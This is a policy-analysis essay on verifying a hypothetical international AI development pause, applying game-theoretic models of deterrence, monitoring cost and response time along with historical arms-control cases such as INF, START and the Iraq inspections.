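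Weissenberger also finds that the inspector sometimes does best not to verify at all. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 0 to the inspector, a false accusation 0.5, and correctly accepting a complying partner 1. Suppose also that there are no outright violators and that the monitoring system correctly clears a complying partner nine times in ten. Verifying is then the better choice only if the chance that the partner is deterrable, meaning it would cheat only if unmonitored, exceeds 5 percent. Below that, the harm from false accusations outweighs the cheating that monitoring would prevent. Weissenberger was writing as relations with Moscow improved, and connects the result to arguments at the time for relaxing verification.

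### Deterring a cheat and reassuring a victim

Both conditions contain p, but the first also depends on T, the possible cheater's gain, and the second on S, the possible victim's loss. An American negotiator could show that China would gain little by cheating, and so needs little deterring, and still not reassure a senator worried about what the United States would lose.

The two payoffs often move together, since a decisive lead for one side is a disaster for the other, but they don't have to move by the same amount. If the cheater's payoff T is 3.2 and the victim's payoff S is −20, a 32 percent chance of detection would deter the rival, but a potential victim who sees a 20 percent chance of cheating would demand a 71 percent chance of detection. If T were 10 and S were 0.6, the victim could tolerate being cheated, but deterring the rival would take an 83 percent chance of detection. Either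 country could cheat or be cheated, so an agreement has to satisfy both conditions for both countries, and the highest requirement determines how much monitoring it needs.

Gan draws a similar distinction between deterring a breakout and keeping one from succeeding. At the deterrence threshold, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government might be unwilling to rely on a rival deciding that cheating isn't worthwhile, and insist on holding that figure to, say, 5 percent. By Gan's formula, this would take nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does. The stricter limit would guard against the possibility that the government has misjudged the cheater's payoffs, though it might look unreasonable to someone who had worked out only the cheater's side of the problem.

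### The most that monitoring can cost

Unlike the analysis so far, Gan's model subtracts the burden of monitoring from each side's payoff. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times per month that it would expose a violation in progress. Over a response window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. In Gan's main example, the window starts at 12 months and shrinks as a pause goes on, and monitoring lowers each side's payoff by 27 × m.

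Deterrence sets a floor on m. The chance of a finding within 12 months must be at least (T − C) / (T − R), which means that

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / 12,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With Gan's payoffs, ln(2.2 / 1.5) is 0.383, so m must be at least 0.032. An average violation would run for 31 months before anyone found it, which is surprisingly slack. The monitoring costs each side 0.86.

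Both sides must consent to monitoring, which sets a ceiling on m. Neither side will accept a monitoring burden greater than what it gains from restraint over racing, so 27 × m can be at most C − R, which is 1.5, and m can be at most 0.056. In Gan's example the floor is below this ceiling, so a deal is possible. Each side is left with 2.5 − 0.86 = 1.64, which is more than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

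The room between floor and ceiling is small. To find the highest T at which a deal works, set the floor equal to the ceiling:

ln[(T − 1) / 1.5] = 12 × 1.5 / 27 = 0.667

T = 1 + 1.5 × e^0.667 = 3.92.

| Successful cheating (T) | Required detection probability | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost to each side | Restraint after paying | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
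| 3.9 | 48% | 0.055 | 1.48 | 1.02 | Barely |
| 10 | 83% | 0.149 | 4.03 | −1.53 | No |
| 50 | 97% | 0.291 | 7.84 | −5.34 | No |

In the bottom two rows, both governments still prefer mutual restraint to a race by 1.5 units, as before, and would sign at once if each could trust the other. They race because the monitoring they would need in place of trust would leave them worse off than the race does. The highest chance of detection they would accept is about 49 percent, so the victim who needed 71 percent can't get it either, because monitoring at that level would leave each side 2.8 units worse off.

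The figure of 3.92 depends on the price of 27, which Gan chose for illustration. Doubling the price rules out a deal even at a T of 3.2. An agreement becomes possible at a T of 10 if the price falls to about 10, and at a T of 50 if it falls to about 5. So if the temptation rises fivefold, the price only has to halve. This encouraging result depends on the assumption that a violation runs the same risk of exposure every month, which means that inspectors who look hard enough will find any violation.

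Real monitoring has blind spots. If one violation in ten happens where inspectors can't see it, p can't exceed 90 percent, and with C and R unchanged, no amount of spending deters a rival whose T is above 16. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm from revealing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

An agreement can raise the highest workable T by making restraint more valuable. Gan considers a pause in which both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it. In this example, the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint falls from 10 to 6.8 percent, and C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each side will accept a greater burden to prevent it. The required detection probability drops from 32 to about 27 percent, and the highest workable T rises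 from 3.9 to a little over 4.2. The effect is modest, and verifying the research would add its own burden.

### If neither side wants to cheat

All this assumes that a state gains more by cheating than by complying when the other side complies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that a race would then be self-defeating for three reasons. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. A system able to defeat every army would be ruinous if its makers lost control of it. The few people who did control it could overturn their own country's government.

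Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Their example gives each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for an open race. A state that advances alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (Their table prints the last two payoffs the other way round, which contradicts their definition of the game.)

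With T at 2 and C at 10, the deterrence formula gives a negative number, so no monitoring is needed to make cheating unprofitable. But each side may still fear that the other will advance anyway. Let t be the probability that the other side complies. Restraint is worth 10t on average, and advancing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Restraint is therefore the better choice when t exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman argue that the level of trust required falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a race widens. They think the gap is very wide, so verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

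That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for being left behind. If it is −20 instead of 0, restraint is worth 10t − 20(1 − t), and the critical level of trust rises from 11 to 72 percent. A government that saw a 50 percent chance that its rival would comply would then need about a 59 percent chance of detection, even though neither side gained anything by cheating. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case for any state. Scoring that outcome 0 and racing 1 is hard to defend unless a race is nearly as bad, which they think it is. Someone who believes that racing offers a fair chance of avoiding domination will reject their numbers and want strong verification.

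They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which would be just as bad, so it builds. Better information about China's program could reverse that decision by lowering the 20 percent estimate, and this is the main thing verification has to do in a trust dilemma.

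It is less certain that leaders would prefer not to cheat. A concentration of power that threatens a country's democracy might not look like a threat to the people who would hold that power. The danger of losing control applies to them as well, and Gan's payoffs allow a rough estimate of how great that danger would have to be for them to prefer not to cheat. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe from a lone advance at 20 percent. At 30 percent, T falls from 3.2 to 2.7 and the required detection probability falls from 32 to 12 percent. At 34 percent, T equals C, and beyond that point the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

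A government can't tell whether its rival's leaders put the danger above or below 34 percent. If American leaders privately thought it was 40 percent and Chinese leaders thought it was 15, the Americans would not want to cheat but would have good reason to fear that China would. Public warnings about the technology are poor evidence of what leaders believe, because a state that planned to cheat would also have a motive to issue them.

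If racing is dangerous enough, verification can also fail to deter cheating at all. Detection deters only if the state that discovers cheating would restart its own program. In Gan's main example it would, because restarting recovers 1.2 in strategic value and adds 0.8 in extra spending and risk. Gan then repeats the exercise with the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which racing from the start of a pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leading country would now rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower, which could advance openly. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race survivable enough.

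## Why detection must come in time to respond

A government that learns of a rival's secret program too late to respond is no better off than one that never learns of it, because it has already lost its position and gets S, the payoff of being cheated. The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the point after which no response can restore the cheated state's position. If that window is a year, a monitoring system that finds half of all secret programs within six months protects a state better than one that finds every program after eighteen months.

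### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

In the 1970s American officials promised "adequate" verification. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could attain. They spoke of adequacy instead, and graded their confidence in it on five levels from high to very low. The report cites testimony by Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, at the Senate's 1979 hearings on SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear arms. A senator could learn from such a grade how sure the analysts were, but not how early a warning would come. Officials of that decade already expected to catch serious cheating early enough to respond, so the next standard changed the emphasis more than the idea.

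By 1987 President Reagan was calling for "effective" verification. His arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, explained the term on December 15 of that year, a week after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Nitze said the United States wanted to be sure the Soviets had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if they had, to find out "in time to respond as necessary". His speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

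At the Senate hearings on the treaty in 1988, Nitze was more demanding. He wanted the United States to detect a significant violation early enough to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit" of it. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes this wording from a later Senate report. A government could pass the December test by noticing a violation and then doing something it thought necessary. The Senate wording also requires the response to take away what the violator gained, so sanctions that left the violator ahead would fail.

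Secretary of State James A. Baker III repeated Nitze's definition in 1992, at the hearings on START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms. He added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk, presumably because small violations can add up. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) still gave timely detection of militarily significant violations as the purpose of verification.

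### What makes a violation militarily significant

Nitze explained how to judge what number of missiles would be significant, but he gave no figure. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could count the banned Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor a factory that had assembled them. Nitze admitted that the Soviets might still hide a missile. But to keep a useful force, they would have had to test the missiles, train troops to operate them and maintain bases, and the United States could detect all of that. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report on his Senate testimony, also notes his point that a hidden force would grow steadily less reliable without flight tests.

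The Soviet Union did leave some missiles undeclared. The treaty required it to eliminate its SS-23s, a shorter-range type, by November 1, 1989. Early in 1990, after the deadline had passed, East Germany publicly announced that it was getting rid of its own SS-23s. Washington first learned from this announcement that three Soviet allies had such missiles, 72 in all. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. American officials concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination. But 72 missiles were few compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed, and Washington pressed for the destruction of the 72 without holding up START.

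People who agree that a state violated a treaty can still disagree about whether the violation was militarily significant. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The Heritage Foundation listed it among the most serious militarily significant violations. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calls it a clear-cut violation but not a militarily significant one, because the radar could not have done much to help shoot down American missiles.

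Large nuclear arsenals made the standard easier to meet. Scowcroft's June 1989 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* asked President Bush to consider whether a START treaty with "inherent verification uncertainties" suited American interests. *Verifying START* answers that both sides would keep so many weapons for retaliation that only large-scale cheating would matter, and that such cheating would be easy to detect.

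It's hard to make the same argument about AI. Analysts could count warheads, but there is no agreed way to estimate how much military advantage a secret training run would give a state. Nitze's point about testing doesn't carry over well either. A state can use a closed network to test a model that finds software flaws, so satellites can't observe the test, and it needs no missile base to keep the model ready. A secret fleet of autonomous drones would be closer to Nitze's case, since its operators would want to practice with it outdoors.

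### From the first violation to a working response

According to Gan, a 1989 American assessment of START verification distinguished collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. A government needs time for each, and its rival keeps advancing in the meantime.

Suppose B starts a forbidden training run in an undeclared data center. The response window opens that day, although A has noticed nothing. Evidence might come from B's chip purchases before the run, from the data center's electricity use during it, or from an informant long afterwards.

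A's government then has to decide what the evidence means, which can take longer than collecting it. In 1987 American agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the question, recalls a committee that split three to three over how to correct seismic readings for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, so the government took three years to correct its mistake. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the original charge, and it could influence how governments judge AI evidence too.

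Once A has decided, its response needs time to take effect. The options differ a good deal in speed:

- Resuming development is probably the fastest, if A has kept its chips and its research teams. Gan's main example assumes that A restarts at once, and variants allow one or two months. A company that had moved its researchers to other work during a long pause might need more.
- A government can announce sanctions within days, but a ban on chip sales does not switch off chips that B already has. It would hurt B mainly when B needed more of them, perhaps a year or more later, so sanctions are better suited to punishing B than to restoring A's position.
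- Countermeasures range from repairing a known software flaw, which can take days, to replacing vulnerable equipment across a power grid, which takes years. New weapons are slow as well. NATO decided in 1979 to answer a new Soviet missile with comparable missiles of its own, and the first of them arrived in Europe in late 1983.

There is no record of how quickly any of these would work against a secret AI program, so all the time estimates for AI, including Gan's, are guesses. An agreement can also weaken the response it depends on. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* describes the worst case as a treaty that is hard to verify, tightly restricts the United States, and leaves it little ability to deny a violator the benefits of cheating. A long AI pause could fit that description if a country that paused let its research capacity decay.

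Gan puts the timing condition in one line. A can restart while still ahead if

detection delay + implementation delay < B's catch-up time.

The left side also includes any time A's government spends deliberating. If the pause is due to end before those delays have passed, A restarts on schedule anyway, and the time remaining in the pause replaces the left side.

### How a pause shortens the response window

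Catch-up time is how long a cheating follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Catching up takes longer than six months because diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

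A simplified version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, makes the calculation short. If diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and at the start contributes u times as much progress as the follower's own research, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ.

The ratio of catch-up time to the original lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead when u is about 3.9, meaning diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The figure is 81 percent in Gan's full model.

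Gan's "agreement clock" runs because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, for civilian customers and safety research. Both comply, and the gap between their best models stays the same. But Gan assumes that each country's computing capacity doubles every six months and that four times the computation only doubles the pace of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A secret program that starts two years into the pause has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and it catches up in less than half the time.

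The shorter the window for catching B in time, the more intensively A has to monitor to keep the same chance of doing so. With Gan's payoffs, deterring B requires 0.383 / w findings per month, where w is the window in months. Neither country gains enough from restraint to justify more than 0.0556 findings per month.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
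|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Monitoring reaches the ceiling when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

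A treaty's fixed deadline for detection would become too long as the pause continues, because the follower would need less time to overtake the leader. Gan gives the example of a one-year standard, which suits the start of the pause. If the follower cheats at month 12, it overtakes the leader after 8.61 months, so inspectors who find out after ten months have met the standard but are too late. A slow government decision can also delay the response too long. Suppose, hypothetically, that evidence takes five months to appear, the cabinet needs two months to decide, and restarting takes one. The total of eight months is fast enough to answer a violation that starts at month 12, with about two and a half weeks to spare, but too slow for one that starts at month 18.

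The next table gives the last month at which Gan's agreement still works, for three prices of monitoring and three delays in restarting.

| Price of monitoring | No delay | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gan's main example | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

At the main price, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Doubling the price raises the critical window to 13.8 months, longer than the twelve months available on the first day, so the agreement can't begin. Unlike the other dates, the 31.8 in the top row marks the month from which Gan's 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

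Gan acknowledges that much of this rests on assumption. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time are judgments taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of progress that comes from diffusion is derived from those two figures, and nobody has measured it. Gan chose the growth rate of computing capacity, the payoffs and the price of monitoring, and fixed the leader's window at twelve months.

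Some of these inputs matter much more than others. If computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9. When Gan doubles the time AI would take, without a pause, to progress from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing top human scientists in every field, the last workable month moves only to 19.1. With the much higher catastrophe risks of the original scenario, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible for the first six months, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

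Gan also assumes, less visibly, that a leader overtaken during the pause loses its strategic position. Yet in the same model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for all 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower no longer benefits from diffusion, and its own research is much slower. Such a violation is a real breakout only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead. A government that doubts this can tolerate later detection than Gan's dates imply.

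The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates. As long as computing capacity keeps growing and the cheater can use it, a program that starts later catches up faster. Satellite photographs or tests that show an unchanged gap between the two countries' models would not reveal that the time needed to catch up had shortened.

### Why equal rivals have less time

A lead gives the leader time to respond, because a follower that cheats must first catch up. Gan tests what happens as the rivals become more alike, which can mean two things.

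If the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader but is six months behind in capability, it needs no help from diffusion and catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 / 4.4), which is more than either country will pay for at Gan's main price. At half that price, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, below the 4.4 months the follower needs, and an agreement can at least begin.

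If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement is still possible if the cheater needs a lead of some length before it can use it decisively. Call that length Δ, measured in months of full-speed progress from the starting point. For a program that starts d months into the pause, the response window in months is

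12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12)].

If a 12-month lead is decisive (Δ = 12), the window is 12 months on the first day, 12 × log₂(1.5) or 7.0 months after one year, and 3.9 months after two. The agreement stops working at month 12.4, compared with month 18.9 in the main example. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never works at Gan's main price. If it takes an 18-month lead, the agreement works until month 22.8.

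Inequality also has a drawback, because a leader with a head start would probably win more than half of the control in an open race. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from restraint and so has more reason to cheat, and the last workable month drops to 10.8.

The United States would have more time to respond to Chinese cheating if Trump is right that it has a large lead than if Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, is right that it has caught up in finding software flaws. A government that overestimates its lead will also overestimate how long it can wait for evidence of cheating.

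### Reducing the head start

Governments will be under pressure to act faster unless an agreement is designed so that the first state to defect gains too small a head start for speed to matter much. Nuclear arsenals already work somewhat like this. The Moscow Times opinion article *Close the Verification Gap* argues that even if a state broke out of New START and deployed hundreds of extra warheads, both sides would still have a deterrent that survives an attack. The other side could therefore take its time to respond.

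For AI, the most developed proposal of this sort puts the restraint into the chips. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can issue verifiable reports of what the chip has done and will do, and it can enforce agreed rules on the chip. Before a government could run forbidden training, it would have to tamper with a large number of chips in its declared data centers, or secretly build or stockpile chips without the processor.

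Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of how much this would help, although Gan doesn't apply them to such chips. The follower that is six months behind and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months if it has as much computing capacity as the leader. It needs 8.0 months if the hardware limits its secret program to a quarter of that capacity, and almost 24 if the limit is 1 percent. At 1 percent, the window is still about nine and a half months after two years of pause, well above the critical 6.89 months. The agreement would then work even if a cabinet responded slowly, provided the hardware kept the secret program that small.

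Inspectors could also find evidence before any forbidden training begins. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one would be 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). With 10,000 compromised devices, the chance would exceed 99.99 percent. Inspectors would still have to recognize the tampering.

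The weakest point is theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a state might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of the controlled system. It would then have the model without having to catch up, and the other side could not take it back by restarting. They also expect existing commercial security designs to often be too weak for rival governments to rely on, so a trustworthy version would take time to develop. Better design would give governments more time to respond, but the plan would still rely on national intelligence agencies to look for evasion and on retaliation to deter it.

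A simpler way to prevent the problem Gan describes, in which later secret programs move faster than early ones, would be to stop the growth of computing capacity. American officials faced a similar choice over spare missiles during the START talks. They worried that the Soviets could use stored missiles to break out of the treaty in a crisis, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991*. Low limits on stored missiles would have constrained Soviet cheating, but the United States needed its own spares and test missiles to keep its force reliable. A freeze on AI chips would do much more harm than a shortage of spare missiles, because most of the chips serve civilian customers.

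## Why states refuse the inspections they ask of others

Inspectors could supply much of the early warning that satellites and spies miss, but governments seldom admit them, even when they demand inspections of others. Coe and Vaynman attribute this refusal to the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to an enemy. For example, a team that checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

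### Who monitors, who arms and what monitoring reveals

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B, that bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence. B may arm, and A may monitor B. (In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states do both, with similar results.)

In each round, A either offers B a share of what they dispute or takes an action that ends the bargaining. The action could be an invasion, a few air strikes, support for a coup, sanctions or its own arms buildup. Coe and Vaynman treat these as equivalent because each involves some loss to A and preserves its power relative to B's. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. After accepting, B can secretly try to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once, since B wants to bargain from its new strength. If it fails, A may or may not detect it, and B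 can try again in the next round.

While state B stays closed, state A can rely only on its own monitoring. Inspections, overflights or declarations would make A more likely to detect an attempt to cheat. They could also help A and hurt B in a conflict, because inspectors may recruit informants, identify targets or notice weaknesses.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. B stays closed to deny A information that would help it in a conflict, not to hide the attempt to arm, since in the model A already knows that B will try. A state with no banned weapons would have the same reason for secrecy, so refusing inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

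### When satellites and spies are enough

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. In slightly changed notation, a deal that leaves B closed is possible when

d × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × G ≥ d × λ × (N − V) − k.

The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Weight of the next round relative to the present one | 0.9 |
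| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds within the round | 10% |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded | 10% |
| N | What B can expect in total once it has armed | 9 |
| V | What B gets if the deal collapses | 4 |
| G | What a deal saves the two sides together | 1 |

If the first round is worth 1 and each later round counts for 0.9 of the one before it, all the rounds together are worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. In the example, a conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 4 and destroy the remaining 1, which a deal would save.

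The left side of the condition is what B risks by cheating, which is the most A can offer it for complying, multiplied by the chance of losing that reward. B loses the reward if A detects the attempt to arm, or if the attempt succeeds and so becomes public. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus the cost of trying. With a 10 percent chance of detection, B risks 0.17 to gain 0.25, so it cheats and no deal is possible. The two sides are equal when the chance of detection is about 20 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

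The 20 percent chance applies to a single round, and a secret program may need many rounds. A cheater who kept trying at those odds would succeed before A detected anything about 36 percent of the time.

An agreement needs more monitoring if the state being monitored can arm faster or would gain more by arming. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much less under the higher limit. They expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like its civilian counterparts.

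### When inspectors have to come in

If unilateral monitoring falls short, B has to open up, and the deal must then meet two conditions. One is the same inequality with a higher τ, and with V and G recalculated because A could now start a conflict while B is exposed. The other is

W + [λ × N + (1 − λ) × V − k / d] ≤ 1 / (1 − d),

where W is what A would get from a conflict while B is open, and V is again B's value when closed. The bracket is what B could expect if it expelled the inspectors and then tried to arm. A deal has to give A at least W and B at least the amount in the bracket, and together they can't exceed everything there is to share.

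In the example, the bracket equals 4.28, so W, A's payoff from a conflict after inspections, can be at most 5.72. Without inspections, that payoff would be 5. If inspections raise it by more than 0.72, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. B can foresee this, so it refuses inspections. Coe and Vaynman call this limit on openness the security requirement.

Whether a state accepts inspections depends on how quickly openness becomes dangerous. Suppose each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection raises the value of a conflict to state A by a fixed amount and lowers its value to state B by the same amount.

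| Rise in A's conflict value per ten points of detection | Least detection A needs | Most detection B can safely allow | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 23% | 46% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 39% | 22% | No |

In the bottom row, exposure both lowers what B can allow and raises what A needs. If A has a better fallback, it concedes less, so B has less to lose by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman expect severe trade-offs between verification and security where the banned activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or similar to something legal, and where other secrets are kept nearby. They compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Production requires a few large plants, but inspectors looking for weapons work would have to search many military bases for an activity that resembles ordinary explosives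 testing. A government that controls the press and runs the relevant sites through its army also has more to lose from an inspection than one whose sites belong to civilian firms. When both states can arm, a severe trade-off for either is enough to prevent a deal.

### Why temptation alone can't prevent a deal

The top row of the table implies that if monitoring reveals only whether B is arming, a deal is possible however large B's temptation to arm is. In the example, even if arming let B take the whole 10, A would need only a 31 percent chance of detecting it in each round.

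The general argument is that a deal with perfect monitoring doesn't weaken state A militarily. Suppose state B could quickly build a decisive weapon, and A could respond only slowly. Without the deal, B would arm. If B cheated under the deal, A would learn of it immediately and respond no more slowly than it would have without the deal. The deal therefore leaves A no worse off if B cheats, and if B complies, it saves B the cost of arming and A the cost of responding. Since B also gains from the deal, the monitoring doesn't have to be perfect.

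This argument has two weak points. Coe and Vaynman's proof assumes that rounds are short, so that a single attempt to arm rarely succeeds before A can react. But an attempt might have an even chance of success within one round and lower B's payoff by 0.5. If conflict would give A 3.5 and B 6, and arming would raise B's value to 8.4, B would expect to gain 0.58 by trying and to lose 0.45, even if A detected every unsuccessful attempt. Without a deal, A could have started the conflict before B tried. Copying a stolen AI model, which might take hours, resembles this case more than building a fleet does. The argument also assumes that A could respond as well under the deal as without it, which may not be true of a country whose research teams have dispersed during a long AI pause.

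In Gan's main example, no agreement is possible once the payoff for successful cheating exceeds about 3.9. This limit exists because Gan counts monitoring as a cost to both countries, so the example does not contradict the result above. If monitoring cost a tenth as much, the limit would be about 1,180, and if it were free, there would be no limit. Higher stakes require more monitoring, but they prevent an agreement only if that monitoring would cost more than restraint is worth or would reveal too much.

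Coe and Vaynman concede in a note that inspections could in theory be too expensive, but they suspect this is rare because inspectors usually cost very little compared with arms or war. Expense and exposure also call for different solutions. A rich state can pay for inspections that its rival can't afford, but the rival would still be exposed because the rich state can't unlearn what its inspectors saw.

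### Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman first test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors were supposed to confirm that it had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Both countries would have done better with a deal in which Iraq disarmed, proved it and was left alone.

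American intelligence could not have supported that deal by itself. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war, and it kept most of its biological program secret until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. When American agencies judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. They knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so a lack of evidence didn't surprise them.

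Inspectors with unlimited access could have determined whether Iraq still had weapons programs. The Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost after the invasion. But the United States was also trying to get Saddam overthrown. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

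The Foreign Service Journal (2010) gives a different explanation. Saddam learned early that if he blocked inspectors for an hour or two while his men "cleansed" a site, he would face nothing worse than continued sanctions and very limited strikes, so he tried to escape the sanctions while conceding as little access as possible. This fits the early years better, when Iraq still had programs to hide. It explains less well why the worst confrontations were over palaces and bodyguards. Saddam could easily have had both motives.

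Iraq also departs from Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that both sides know how dangerous openness is for the inspected state. Senior American officials mostly did not see how much the inspections threatened Saddam personally, and they took his refusals as proof that he had weapons. If they had understood the threat, they might have read his refusals differently, although it isn't clear that they would have offered him safety in exchange for access.

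### Battleships and bombers

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspections to check the number of ships were "clearly unnecessary". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but they would notice a large one.

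Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription had trained reserves who looked like civilians. Inspections could have helped. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament on site after 1919, and even the French, who wanted Germany treated strictly, admitted that this had worked.

France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused. The Admiralty explained internally that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was partly worried about how France would react. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little Britain could do to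 keep that promise. The United States objected because Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman examined British and American records and found little support for one rival explanation, that governments wanted to restrict offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Governments argued over which weapons were offensive, but each tended to classify the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

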